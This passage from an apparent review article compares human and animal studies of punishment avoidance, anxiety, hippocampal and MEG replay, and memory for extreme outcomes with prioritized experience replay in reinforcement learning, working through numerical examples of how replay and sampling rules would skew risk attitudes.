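Bad outcomes can also affect choices in a way that doesn't involve learning. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (Sharp, Russek and colleagues, 2022), 192 people chose between two actions, each of which could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. On reward-seeking trials, a gold circle earned a point and a black one had no effect. On punishment-avoidance trials, a black circle cost a point and a gold one had no effect. The current rules stayed on the screen while people decided.

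People often kept avoiding actions that had produced black circles, even on trials where black circles were harmless. They were better at ignoring gold circles when those had no value. They also adjusted their strategy when reward trials became more common, but not when punishment trials did.

People used what they knew about black circles on trials where it didn't matter, so having learned the wrong odds cannot be the whole explanation. More accurate replay would not correct this mistake, because someone who applies accurate odds to the wrong goal can still choose poorly.

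Sharp and colleagues added up the influence of each type of circle across the strategies that used this knowledge, and found that gold circles had more influence than black ones. People were less flexible about avoiding punishment, but they did not give it more total weight. In simulations, an agent with this inflexibility avoided punishment as well as a fully flexible one, but earned less reward.

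Inflexible avoidance may be more common among people who worry a lot, but the evidence is weak. The relationship was not significant on its own (p = 0.16). It became significant after the analysis accounted for other symptoms and general features of how people did the task (p = 0.04), but it was no longer significant after a stricter correction for multiple tests (p = 0.08).

### Anxiety and the weight of punishment

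*Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser, 2023) studied choices that combined reward and punishment. People chose between two options 200 times. One was more likely to pay money, but it sometimes played an unpleasant sound that included a scream. The other paid less often and never played the sound. The probabilities drifted over time, so people had to keep learning.

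People who felt more anxious during the task were more likely to choose the safe option, which meant giving up some reward. The researchers first found this in about 370 people, then again in a second group of about 630. The relationship was small in both groups, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13. General symptoms of anxiety did not reliably predict people's choices, so the result is more about how people felt at the time than whether they were anxious by nature.

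The fitted models separated how fast people learned about the sound from how much it mattered to them. Anxious people gave more weight to the sound relative to the money, which helped explain their choices. They did not learn faster from punishment and, if anything, learned more slowly, but the measure of learning speed was unreliable, with a correlation of −0.45 between scores from two sessions. Yamamori and colleagues contrast their result with a meta-analysis that linked symptoms of anxiety and depression to faster learning from punishment.

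The explanation based on relative weight also has a weakness. Participants chose how loud the sound was, so it was probably more unpleasant for some than for others. When the researchers accounted for how unpleasant each person found it, anxiety still predicted avoidance, but the relative weight of punishment no longer reliably explained the link between the two.

If anxious people dislike the sound more, avoiding it may not be a mistake, and correcting how often they replay each outcome would not change their preference.

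### Losses in choices learned from experience

Loss aversion is the best-known form of the claim that bad outcomes count for more than good ones when people make choices. Much of the evidence comes from situations where people know what they stand to gain or lose. Baumeister and colleagues cite thought experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, in which people expected to be more upset by losing a sum of money than pleased by gaining it. Rozin and Royzman point to the endowment effect, in which people demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. They also note that loss aversion does not always occur.

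These findings may not carry over to probabilities that people learn by trial and error. Yamamori and colleagues cite evidence that people can choose differently when they learn probabilities from experience instead of reading them. In the second experiment by Lefebvre and colleagues, people learned from experience with real losses, and they still learned more from good surprises than from bad ones.

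That experiment cannot rule out loss aversion, however, because every symbol had the same possible win and the same possible loss. Suppose a person feels losses $\lambda$ times as strongly as gains, and a symbol wins with probability $p$. Measured in units of €0.50, its value to that person is

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

This rises with $p$ for any positive $\lambda$, so the symbol with the better odds is the better choice for everyone, however much they dislike losing. An experiment to measure $\lambda$ would need to offer choices in which loss aversion changes which option is best, such as a choice between a sure zero and an even chance of winning or losing 10.

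Even then, people's choices would reflect both how much losses hurt and how much people learn from them. Someone who feels a loss of 10 as a loss of 20 would, with equal learning rates, value the even gamble at −5 and refuse it. With the average rates from the first experiment by Lefebvre and colleagues, the value would be −1.4. With the rates from the second, it would be +1.4, and the person would take the gamble despite being strongly loss-averse.

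A general rule that bad is stronger than good therefore can't predict how replaying emotional experiences affects risk attitudes. People don't reliably remember bad outcomes better than good ones. They often learn less from bad outcomes when they have chosen freely, though this difference may disappear or reverse when they have no choice. The rule is best supported for choices themselves, since people are slow to stop avoiding a punishment and anxious people give up reward to escape one. Whether a particular learner becomes too cautious or too bold has to be measured in the setting where it learns.

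## What brains replay and how choices follow

Researchers can partly observe which experiences a brain replays. In rats, each place on a track activates its own set of hippocampal neurons, so researchers can detect a replayed path with electrodes. In people, they use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They record the activity pattern that each of several pictures produces, then look for the same patterns in quick succession when the pictures are no longer on the screen. Both methods let researchers compare what a brain replays with what the animal or person chooses next.

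### Replaying what would change a choice

PER replays surprising experiences more often, even when they can't improve the learner's choices. For example, a diner who already avoids a restaurant gains nothing from learning that it is even worse than they thought. In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that a learner should replay whatever would most improve its future choices. *Exploring replay* explains that, in their theory, an update matters only if it changes what the learner does.

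The priority of an experience is its gain multiplied by its need. Need is the number of times the learner expects to return to the situation, with later visits counting for less. Gain is the extra reward it expects on each visit because the replay changed its choice there:

$$\text{gain} = \sum_a Q_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \;-\; \sum_a Q_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$$

Here $Q_{\text{new}}(a)$ is the learned value of action $a$ after the replay, and $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a)$ are the probabilities of choosing it before and after. Both sums use the new values, so the formula evaluates the old choice probabilities by the learner's current estimates.

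Suppose a learner values option A at 5 and option B at 4, always picks the option with the higher value, and needs only one replay to move an estimate all the way to the new value. The table shows four experiences it could replay.

| What the experience teaches | Surprise | Choice afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 8 | 3 | A | 0 |
| A is worth 1 | 4 | B | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| B is worth 7 | 3 | B | 7 − 5 = 2 |
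| B is worth −6 | 10 | A | 0 |

A learner that prioritized surprise would first replay the disaster at B. That replay has no gain, because the learner was going to pick A anyway. The most useful experience to replay is the one that shows A has become worse. Replaying that experience is worth 30 if the learner expects to face the choice ten more times and doesn't discount the future, but nothing if the choice will never come up again.

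The disaster is worth replaying if the learner sometimes picks B by mistake. If it makes that mistake one time in ten and the replay stops it from doing so, the gain is a tenth of the difference between 5 and −6, or 1.1. Careless learners therefore have more reason than careful ones to replay disasters they already know to avoid.

Gain is higher for bad news about the preferred option and good news about the rejected one. Palminteri and colleagues found the opposite bias in people's learning rates, which were higher for news that confirmed their choices. The two findings are compatible because gain determines which experiences a learner replays, while the learning rate determines how far each one moves the estimate.

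One objection to Mattar and Daw's theory is that a learner would have to know what a replay will teach before deciding whether to do it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* proposes a mechanism that avoids this problem by selecting experiences according to how often they occurred and how the environment is laid out. Early in learning, this mechanism often produces the same sequences as Mattar and Daw's rule, and simulated agents that used it learned to navigate almost as well. Brains could therefore produce replay that looks optimal without calculating in advance what each replay would teach.

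Mattar and Daw also left uncertainty out of their simulations, so their theory doesn't directly cover gambles. The simplest extension to gambles would skew the learner's estimates. Suppose a learner can choose between the earlier lever, which pays 6 nine times in ten and loses 4 otherwise, and a sure 4.8. The learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and starts with the correct estimate of 5 for the lever. Replaying the loss would lower this estimate to 4.1 and make the learner switch to the sure payoff, for an apparent gain of 0.7. Replaying a 6 after that would raise the estimate only to 4.29, which is too little to change the choice, so this replay would have no gain. The learner would therefore keep choosing the sure payoff, even though the lever is better on average, and would have no reason to replay the payoffs that would correct its estimate.

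For a lever with nine payoffs of 4 and one of 14, against a guaranteed 5.2, the same rule raises the estimate from 5 to 5.9 and leaves it there. This learner keeps pulling the lever, so new payoffs can correct the mistake. In both cases the rare outcome gets too much weight, as it does under uncorrected PER, because the learner treats one remembered payoff as new evidence about the average. Replaying every payoff in its true proportion would avoid the error.

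### Poor moves, replayed and then dropped

*The roles of online and offline replay in planning* (Eldar, Lièvre et al., 2020) tested 40 people on a game with eight pictures, each worth a certain number of points. The pictures formed a hidden grid, and people learned its layout by moving up, down, left or right between them. Some trials allowed one move and others two. With two moves, the best plan often began with a move that would have been poor on its own. Later, the researchers changed the points and then swapped the positions of some pictures, which showed how flexibly each person could adjust.

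After a move, the MEG recordings showed signs that people were replaying it, with about 130 milliseconds between the picture they had left and the picture they had reached. The signs were strongest after surprising outcomes in the more flexible people. After strong replay of a move, people were less likely to choose it the next time they were in the same position. These changes of mind increased the share of the available reward they collected by 11.1%.

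Antonov and others later called this pattern pessimized replay, because people seemed to favour replaying their bad choices. A priority based on gain would produce this pattern even if bad outcomes were no more memorable than good ones. Eldar and colleagues point out that people were already choosing better than chance, so many of their good moves needed no revision and replaying them would have taught little. However, the correlation between replaying a move and later dropping it was weak, averaging only 0.04 (p = 0.04) among the 25 people with measurable replay.

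Replay during rest related to choice differently. In the two-minute breaks between blocks of trials, the less flexible people were more likely to replay moves they often made. People also tended to replay paths that had produced larger reward prediction errors, whether good or bad. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* proposes that such unsigned errors trigger replay during rest, which is close to the rule in PER. In the break after the points changed, people replayed moves they later chose, before they had tried them under the new points.

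The same people could therefore replay a move before abandoning or adopting it, so how often someone replays a path is not enough to predict whether they will take it.

### How forgetting makes poor moves worth replaying

Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, used a simulated learner to explain why replaying poor moves might help. The learner has a value for each move and an internal model of where each move leads. It chooses by the values alone, so the model affects its choices only through replay, when the learner uses it to work out what a move should be worth and adjusts the value accordingly. Both the values and the model fade over time.

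The values fade towards the average reward the learner has received so far. Suppose the best move is worth 10, a poor move is worth 2, and the learner averages 9 because it usually chooses well. If a fifth of the gap closes after each trial, the best move slips only to 9.8 after one trial, while the poor one rises to 3.4. After five trials the poor move has reached 6.7, and the learner may soon try it. The learner also refreshes the best move's value by continuing to make that move, but it rarely makes the poor one, so it depends on replay to remember how bad that move is.

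Forgetting the internal model also affects good and poor moves differently. A learner that has entirely forgotten where its moves lead can only value each one at the average of all the pictures, say 5. That is much too low for the best move, but it is still below 6.7, so even this rough estimate shifts the poor move's value in the right direction.

Replay can also make choices worse when the learner's internal model is inaccurate. Suppose a learner correctly values A at 5 and B at 3, but its model wrongly predicts that A leads to a picture worth 2. Replaying A lowers its value to 2 and makes the learner switch to B. The learner calculates the gain as 3 − 2 = 1, but each choice of B actually yields 2 less than A would. The learner cannot detect the mistake by calculating gain, because that calculation relies on the same faulty model.

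Antonov and colleagues fitted their learner to the choices of the people in Eldar's experiment. According to the fitted model, 20 of them replayed substantially, mostly poor moves, and this raised their chance of choosing the best move by 5.11% on average. Replay worsened the choices of two of the 20, both of whom had internal models that faded very quickly. Antonov and colleagues conclude that replay is dangerous for people who cannot tell how unreliable their knowledge has become.

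These figures come from the fitted model, not from direct measurements of replay. The model also implies that people often replayed moves other than the one they had just made, but the MEG study did not detect this kind of replay. Antonov and colleagues suggest that replay of half-forgotten moves may be too indistinct to decode. That is plausible, but much of the replay in their account remains unconfirmed.

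When the brain replays from an internal model, it may also replay an outcome that the move never produced, and importance weights cannot correct this error.

### Replaying the way into danger

Rats sometimes replay a path they are about to avoid. Pfeiffer cites a 2017 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which rats received shocks at one end of a track. When they later approached that end, they replayed the path into the shock zone just before turning back. Gain can account for this, because a reminder of the shock makes turning back the better choice.

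It can also explain why animals do not replay every disappointment. Rats that run back and forth between two rewards do more reverse replay when a reward increases and less when it decreases. Replaying the smaller reward would not improve their choices, because they have nowhere better to go. Replaying a shock could help, because rats can avoid it by staying where they are.

*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* gives less support to the idea that replay guides avoidance. It reports on four rats in a maze with safe arms and shock arms. Most replay happened at the main reward site between trials, and it favoured neither kind of arm. Only eight replays occurred just before a rat entered an arm. One rat twice replayed the way up a shock arm and then chose the safe one, like the rats on Wu's track. On trials where it had no choice of arm, another rat produced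 two pairs of replays that looked like deliberation, first up a shock arm and then up a safe one.

Wise, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation*, looked for similar replay in 28 people. Participants chose between paths of pictures that led to one of two end pictures, each with a changing chance of an electric shock. On some trials they chose between different paths to the same two ends without seeing the outcome, so they had to infer which path was safer from what they had learned on other trials. While planning on those trials, the people who relied most on such inferences showed more activity matching the end they then chose. Wu's rats had instead replayed the end they avoided. Wise and colleagues note that their participants were planning deliberately, whereas the rats were reacting to a threat as they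 moved around.

After an outcome, the brain activity of Wise's participants resembled the end picture they had *not* chosen, whether or not they had received a shock. Reverse replay of the paths was stronger after shocks than after safe outcomes. If this extra replay made people learn more from shocks, their learning rate should have been higher for shocks than for safe outcomes. On average it was not significantly higher (p = 0.40), though people varied and the sample was small.

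The replay measure subtracts one direction of replay from the other, so a drop in forward replay after a shock would look the same as a rise in reverse replay. People also avoided paths they thought were dangerous, so they had less recent experience of those paths. Wise and colleagues acknowledge that their task cannot fully separate the effects of danger, choice and experience on what people replay.

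Jessica McFadyen, Yunzhe Liu and Raymond Dolan studied choices that could lead to either reward or punishment. McFadyen told Medical Xpress (2023) that the idea came from rodents, which replay both paths they want to take and paths they want to avoid. In the human experiment, people replayed rewarding paths more before they decided to avoid the uncertain option. If each replay simply made an option more attractive, they should have chosen the uncertain option instead. They may have been considering what they would give up by avoiding it, in which case replay was part of weighing the decision but did not determine the choice.

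Gambles allow a closer test because the experimenter knows the odds. In *Excessive neural replay of aversive and uncertain options predicts human irrational decision-making*, Seow, McFadyen and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between two outcomes. Each outcome lay at the end of a path of three pictures and could be a reward, a shock or nothing. While deciding, people replayed a path more strongly if it led to a worse outcome or if they were less certain to end up on it.

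People chose the option with the higher expected value about 77% of the time. When they did not, their replay was more strongly associated with bad outcomes and uncertainty. In people with more obsessive-compulsive tendencies, replay depended more on how bad the outcome was, and this dependence was more closely linked to choosing the lower-valued option.

Seow and colleagues call these lower-valued choices irrational, but whether they are depends on how much a person dislikes shocks. Their calculation assumes that a shock of size 3 exactly cancels a reward of size 3. An even chance of a reward of 4 or a shock of 3 then has an expected value of 0.5, so choosing a certain outcome of nothing instead counts as irrational. For someone who minds shocks one and a half times as much as they enjoy rewards, the gamble is worth −0.25, and refusing it is the right choice. The same dislike could make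 that person replay the shock more. The results also don't separate refusing good gambles from accepting bad ones, so they cannot show whether this kind of replay goes with caution or with risk-taking.

Rats foraging under the threat of a predator's attack pose a similar problem. They often pause partway along a track and then either turn back or carry on, and the pauses look alike in both cases. A rat that turns back may have made a considered decision or, if the predator has just attacked, may be making a rapid escape. Experimenters therefore need to know what the rat was doing before the choice as well as where it ended up.

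### Whether replay causes the choice

An experimenter who measures only replay and choice can't tell why someone who replays a loss then refuses a gamble. The replay may have corrected an overestimate of the gamble's value, or it may have made an accurate estimate too pessimistic. The person may also have already decided to refuse, in which case the replay didn't affect the decision.

Knowing each option's true value helps to tell whether replay corrects choices or distorts them. In Eldar's experiment, the changes in choice that followed replay earned people more, so if replay affected those choices, it probably corrected them. But the experiment could not show that replay had an effect, and according to the article's plain-language summary, more studies are needed to find out whether these kinds of replay have a causal role.

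Avoidance might also cause the replay. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible paths more when planning was more useful. After seeing the result, they replayed paths more if they had visited them less in the recent past, which may help preserve their memory of those paths. Someone who avoids a dangerous path visits it less, and might replay it more for that reason alone. Frequent replay of a bad experience would then result from having already learned to stay away.

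To establish causation, researchers have to interfere with replay. Pfeiffer lists several rodent experiments that disrupted the hippocampal ripples in which most replay occurs. The disruption impaired the animals' memory, which is good evidence that ripples contribute to learning. But disrupting ripples affects replay of good and bad experiences alike, so it is like removing an artificial agent's whole replay buffer. The question here is what happens when the buffer returns some records too often. The ripple experiments don't show, for example, that extra replays of a shock would make a rat too cautious.

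Other work has begun to identify what controls the content and location of replay. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (*Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*) trained rats on a maze designed to separate the size of a reward from how unexpected it was, and found that reward-prediction signals influenced what the rats later replayed. Kleinman and Foster (*Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, 2025) found that where replay occurs depends on dopamine. Researchers might be able to use dopamine to shift where replay occurs. But dopamine also affects learning and motivation directly, so a change in the animal's choices might not come from the change in replay.

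A more decisive experiment would interrupt only the replays of a gamble's losses, then offer the animal a choice between that gamble and sure payoffs of various sizes. If those replays had been correcting an overestimate of the gamble's value, the animal should now accept the gamble too readily. If they had been distorting an accurate estimate, its choices should now better match the gamble's true average payoff. If they had accompanied its decisions without influencing them, its choices should stay the same.

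## Extreme outcomes in memory and human risk-taking

Asking people what they remember about a gamble is much easier than interrupting their replay of it. For more than a decade, Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan, Marcia Spetch and their collaborators have had people learn gambles from experience, recorded which ones they chose, and then tested their memory of the outcomes. These experiments are the closest human test of whether selective memory changes risk attitudes.

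### Gambles behind doors

The task came from work with pigeons. People usually prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average payoff, but gamble to avoid a sure loss. Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2018), in *Comparative inspiration*, recount how researchers repeatedly failed to find this pattern in pigeons. When the researchers gave people the pigeons' version of the task, people didn't show the pattern either.

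In the human task, people click on pictures of doors to win or lose points. A safe door always gives the same result, such as 20 points. A risky door gives one of two results with equal probability, such as 0 or 40, and has the same average as the safe door. Nobody tells the participants the odds, so they learn them over 400 to 600 trials. To limit the hot stove effect, some trials show only one door, which participants must open.

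Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, gave the same 56 students both this task and written descriptions of the same gambles. The students chose the safe option for gains and gambled on losses when the gambles were described, but did the reverse when they had learned the gambles from the doors. In a second experiment, 27 people learned the doors and then chose without seeing further results. They still gambled more for gains than for losses, so the pattern doesn't depend on the excitement of winning or losing points between choices.

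People also gamble more for larger rewards when no losses are involved. When one pair of doors offers a sure 20 or a gamble on 0 or 40, and another offers a sure 60 or a gamble on 40 or 80, people gamble more in the second pair. The researchers explain this with the extreme-outcome rule, which holds that people choosing from experience overweight the best and worst outcomes of a context, here 80 and 0. The rule also explains why people's willingness to gamble on 0 or 40 depends on the other doors. They gamble more when the other doors lose points, which makes 40 the best outcome, than when the other doors pay more, which makes 0 the worst.

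People avoid the door that can give the worst outcome more than they seek the door that can give the best. Across their experiments, Madan and colleagues typically found strong risk aversion for the lower-valued pair and near neutrality for the higher-valued pair. Pigeons behave like people when one of the outcomes is zero, but not when every choice earns some food, so they may just be avoiding getting nothing.

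### What people remember about the doors

After people make their choices, the researchers usually give them two memory tests. In one, people see each door and type the first number of points that comes to mind. In the other, they estimate the percentage of the time that each door gave each outcome.

In *Living near the edge*, Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2018) used both tests with 55 people. The low-value pair offered a sure 25 or a gamble on 5 and 45, and the high-value pair offered a sure 75 or a gamble on 55 and 95. By the second half of the task, people chose the low-value gamble 24.4% of the time and the high-value gamble 53.3% of the time. For both risky doors, the extreme outcome was more likely to come to mind first. Although each risky door's two outcomes were equally likely, people judged that 5 had come up 37 percentage points more often than 45, and that 95 had come up 12 points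 more often than 55.

Errors of this size could change how people value the gambles. If the two estimates for each door added up to 100%, someone who averaged the outcomes using them would value the low-value gamble at about 17.5 instead of 25, and the high-value gamble at about 77.4 instead of 75. The first error is about three times the second, which fits the lopsided choices.

The more people overestimated how often 5 occurred, the more they tended to avoid its door (a correlation of −0.33), and the more they overestimated how often 95 occurred, the more they tended to choose its door (0.28). In a version with only losses, the corresponding correlations were −0.44 and 0.44. The analysis accounted for how often each person had actually seen each outcome, but the memory tests came after the choices, so these correlations can't show that memory caused the preferences.

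Mason, Madan and colleagues (2022), in *Biased confabulation in risky choice*, tested whether making choices causes the memory bias. They told 117 people that each door represented a neighbourhood and that each number was the amount of cash someone kept at home there. The participants opened one door at a time and never chose between options. They still recalled more numbers from the extreme ranges, so the bias doesn't depend on making choices.

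In these experiments each outcome came from a range. For example, one risky door gave a number between 100 and 190 or between 500 and 590. When people listed the numbers they remembered, they had seen only 3% to 5% of them behind that door, but around two thirds fell within its ranges. A model in which people made up numbers from the right ranges fitted better than one in which they recalled individual outcomes imprecisely. This differs from a replay buffer, which returns exact records.

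People who recalled more numbers from an extreme range also gave more distorted estimates of the door's average. This held for both risky doors in all three experiments, although everyone did the recall test first, which may have influenced the estimates. The link between recall and choice was weaker. Only one of the four correlations in the two experiments with choices was statistically significant (−0.53). In that case, people who recalled more low numbers for the low-value door were less likely to gamble on it.

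The preference can last for at least a week. Guo, Simonsen and colleagues (2025), in *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, taught 277 people about safe and risky doors and had them choose again, without feedback, after delays of up to seven days. The participants remained more willing to gamble for gains than for losses, though any delay made them slightly more cautious about both gains and losses.

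### What makes an outcome extreme

The best and worst outcomes might stand out because they are the ends of the range, or because they have close neighbours on only one side and so are harder to confuse with other outcomes. Ludvig, Madan and colleagues separated these explanations by adding another risky door to each pair. For one group, the new low-value door gave 6 or 44, almost the same as the existing door's 5 or 45. For the other group, it gave 24 or 26. The new high-value doors followed the same pattern.

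Putting a 6 next to the 5 didn't weaken the 5's influence, as it should have if an extreme outcome needs to be distinctive. People also treated the door with 6 or 44 much like the one with 5 or 45, while they were close to indifferent between the door with 24 or 26 and a sure 25. An outcome therefore seems to gain weight from being near the end of the range, even if it isn't the very best or worst.

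These results came from an experiment with only gains. When the researchers mixed gains and losses, the difference in risk-taking in the group with remote neighbours was 7 percentage points instead of 30 and was barely significant. They suggest that people may have remembered whether a door won or lost points and paid less attention to the amounts. Madan and colleagues also cite work by Konstantinidis, Taylor and Newell in which the effect was largest for small rewards and shrank when rewards reached the thousands.

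Holwerda and Newell (2020), in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, tested whether people give an outcome more weight when it is far from the average. In their first experiment, 210 students chose between a sure 50 and a gamble on 10 or 90, which were always the worst and best outcomes. For one group, the other options paid little, so 90 was far from the average of everything they saw. For the other group, they paid a lot, so 10 was far from the average. If distance adds weight, the first group should have gambled more, but if anything it gambled slightly less.

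The outlier came to mind first more often, so a group of people can remember one outcome better without their choices shifting towards it. This seriously challenges the idea that memory for extremes drives the preference, though Holwerda and Newell acknowledge that their lopsided set of outcomes may have affected choices in some other way. In a second experiment, they added a separate gamble on 0 or 100 so that none of the outcomes they were studying was the best or worst. The choices did not fit an account based on distance from the average, and they were also evidence against the idea that only the single best and worst outcomes matter.

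The range of outcomes people see early may matter most. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) had 372 people learn about a low-value gamble that gave 20 or 40 and a high-value gamble that gave 60 or 80. An additional door either gave 5 or 95, which made the other outcomes less extreme, or gave 45 or 55, which did not. People who met the 5-or-95 door in the first half of training later chose the high-value gamble 10 percentage points more often than the low-value one. The difference was 22 points for people who met that door in the second half or never.

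The evidence for this early effect is modest. The planned comparisons between groups were only just significant (p = 0.044 and 0.035), the overall test was not significant (p = 0.12), and a Bayesian version of it favoured no difference. Two other experiments in the same paper, with 382 people in total, found no lasting effect of early luck. People who started with an 80% chance of the better outcome preferred the risky doors at first but no longer did by the end, after the odds had reversed and then evened out. People seem to keep updating their estimate of how likely an outcome is, even if they decide early how good it is compared with the others.

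### Outcomes that are both rare and extreme

When people learn from experience, they usually choose as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. For example, most people gamble when they are told they can have either a 5% chance of $100 or a sure $5, but they generally take the $5 when they learn the same odds by trial and error.

A common explanation is that people base each choice on a handful of remembered outcomes. Someone who recalls three random outcomes of a gamble has a 73% chance of missing one that happens 10% of the time. People also give more weight to recent outcomes, and a rare outcome is unlikely to have happened recently.

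Extreme outcomes have the opposite effect, and many rare events are also extreme. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested rarity and extremity together, using data from 241 people. For one group, the rare outcome was a win or loss of 40, the largest in the task. For the other, the rare outcome was 0 and the large win or loss was common. After each choice, people saw the outcomes of both doors, so they could still learn about a door they avoided.

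The third column of the table shows how often someone would gamble if they averaged three random outcomes and chose the better option.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Gambling rate with three random outcomes | People's gambling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 40 | win 4 | 27% | 24.4% |
| 10% chance of losing 40 | lose 4 | 73% | 79.1% |
| 90% chance of winning 40 | win 36 | 73% | 91.3% |
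| 90% chance of losing 40 | lose 36 | 27% | 6.7% |

People underweighted the rare outcome in all four cases, but less so in the first two, where it was also extreme. Drawing three outcomes at random can't explain this difference, because that rule gives the same two gambling rates whether or not the rare outcome is extreme. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues therefore added a small boost to the chance of recalling an extreme outcome. If the boost adds five percentage points to that chance on each draw, the gambling rate rises to 39% for the rare win and falls to 14% for the common loss. The gap is 24 points, compared with about 18 in the real choices.

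Rarity had a much larger effect than extremity in this experiment. The estimate for extremity is also uncertain because it comes from comparing gambles over gains with gambles over losses, which people may treat differently for other reasons.

### The case for sampling extremes more often

Utility-weighted sampling, which favours extreme outcomes, is meant to steady the estimate of a person who judges an option by imagining only a few of its outcomes. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, give this formula for it:

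$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,\bigl|u(o) - \bar{u}\bigr|$$

Here $p(o)$ is the true probability of outcome $o$, $u(o)$ is its utility, or how good it is for the person, and $\bar{u}$ is the average utility. The person imagines the outcome with probability $q(o)$, which is higher for outcomes whose utility is further from $\bar{u}$. To correct for this, the person gives each imagined outcome the importance weight $p(o)/q(o)$ and takes the weighted average.

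This is very close to PER. If an agent's estimate is correct, the distance from the average equals the size of the TD error, so the formula gives the same sampling as PER with $\alpha = 1$.

A 10% chance of losing 100 has an average outcome of −10. The loss is 90 away from that average and the zero is 10 away, so under the formula the person imagines each outcome half the time. With many samples, the weighted average is close to −10 and its variance is 64% lower than with ordinary sampling, but with few samples the weights can't fully correct the estimate. If a person imagines two outcomes and both are losses, the weighted average is −100 whatever the weights are. This happens a quarter of the time, and the expected estimate across all samples of two is −30.

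So the method reduces variance at the price of some bias, and whether this is worthwhile depends on the number of samples. Nobandegani and colleagues, in a paper that is also called *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* but has the subtitle *A Rational Metacognitive Account*, object that the formula is optimal only when that number is large. The example bears them out:

| Outcomes imagined | Mean squared error, ordinary sampling | Mean squared error, utility-weighted sampling |
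|---|---|---|
| 2 | 450 | 2,050 |
| 5 | 180 | 341 |
| 8 | 112.5 | 109 |
| 10 | 90 | 68 |

Utility-weighted sampling has lower squared error here only when eight or more outcomes are sampled, yet a sample of three best explained people's choices in the experiment on rare and extreme outcomes. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overlooking a disaster might still accept the less accurate estimate, because with two sampled outcomes, ordinary sampling misses the possible loss 81% of the time and utility-weighted sampling misses it only 25% of the time.

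Nobandegani and colleagues propose multiplying the formula by a factor that depends on the number of samples $s$:

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{|u(o)-\bar{u}|\,\sqrt{s}}}$$

The factor is largest for outcomes near the average, so a person with little time should imagine ordinary outcomes more often than under the original formula. As $s$ grows, the factor approaches 1 and the two formulas converge.

Whether the original formula can explain the door experiments depends on which average a person uses. If they use each door's own average, 5 and 45 are equally far from 25, so neither gets extra samples. If they use the average over all the doors, 50, then 5 is 45 points away and 45 is only 5 points away, so the 5 comes up nine times as often. Madan and colleagues report that the model of Lieder and colleagues fitted their results very well. But Holwerda and Newell did not find a priority based on distance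 from the overall average in people's choices.

### How people differ from a prioritized buffer

PER without importance weights overweights rare outcomes and values 50/50 gambles correctly, whereas people who learn from experience underweight rare outcomes and misjudge 50/50 gambles. With a squared-error loss and $\alpha = 1$, an uncorrected PER agent would value the four gambles in the experiment on rare and extreme outcomes at 10, −10, 30 and −30. The sure alternatives were 4, −4, 36 and −36, so the agent would take the first and last gambles and refuse the other two. Most people did the opposite in each case.

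An agent with a Huber loss behaves more like people because it can neglect rare outcomes. But it still values an even gamble at the midpoint of its two outcomes, so it would have no reason to avoid the door that gives 5 or 45.

Ranking the errors by size doesn't help either. In the rank-based version of PER, 5 and 45 tie, because both are 20 away from the door's average. Priority would reproduce the human pattern only if it depended on where an outcome ranks among all the outcomes in the context and was highest near both ends. If a learner counted 5 and 95 twice and the other outcomes once, it would value the low-value gamble at 18.3 and the high-value gamble at 81.7, so it would avoid the first and choose the second.

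People avoid risk at the low end more strongly than they seek it at the high end, so a learner that matched them would need to boost the worst outcomes more than the best. This asymmetry may reflect a more general tendency to remember lower outcomes as more frequent, since people in one group judged that 74 had come up more often than 76. The learner would also have to base its choices on a small sample, or the boost would make it overweight rare extremes. If the 2026 result holds up, the learner would set an outcome's priority early in learning, whereas PER recalculates it at every replay.

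Arousal that depends only on the size of an outcome would not work as the replay priority. When all the doors lost points, people overestimated how often they had lost 5, the smallest loss in the task, as well as how often they had lost 95.

### Whether replay causes the pattern

None of these experiments recorded brain activity, so they don't show that people replayed the extreme outcomes more often. An extreme outcome could gain its influence when a person first stores it, when the brain replays it later, or when the person recalls it to make a choice.

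Some results limit the role replay could play. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study already showed the pattern at the end of learning, so it doesn't require replay during a night's sleep. Madan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people had to choose quickly and had less time between trials. These people took more risks overall but overweighted extremes just as much, which suggests that the bias doesn't depend on long deliberation.

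Some evidence suggests that storage matters. *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions From Experience* reports four experiments in which people sampled the outcomes of gambles, sometimes learning what each outcome was worth only afterwards. On average, they made riskier choices when they learned the values later. An outcome can't stand out as the best or worst while its value is unknown, so delaying this information is a promising way to separate storage from later recall. However, the experiments did not measure replay.

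The best causal evidence concerns recall. Madan and colleagues describe an experiment in which each outcome had its own picture. Late in the task, people saw the picture for a past win just before some of their choices, and they became more likely to gamble. Madan and colleagues also describe an experiment by St-Amand, Sheldon and Otto in which a preliminary exercise encouraged people to think in general impressions instead of specific details. Those people took fewer risks and showed no bias towards extremes when they recalled the outcomes.

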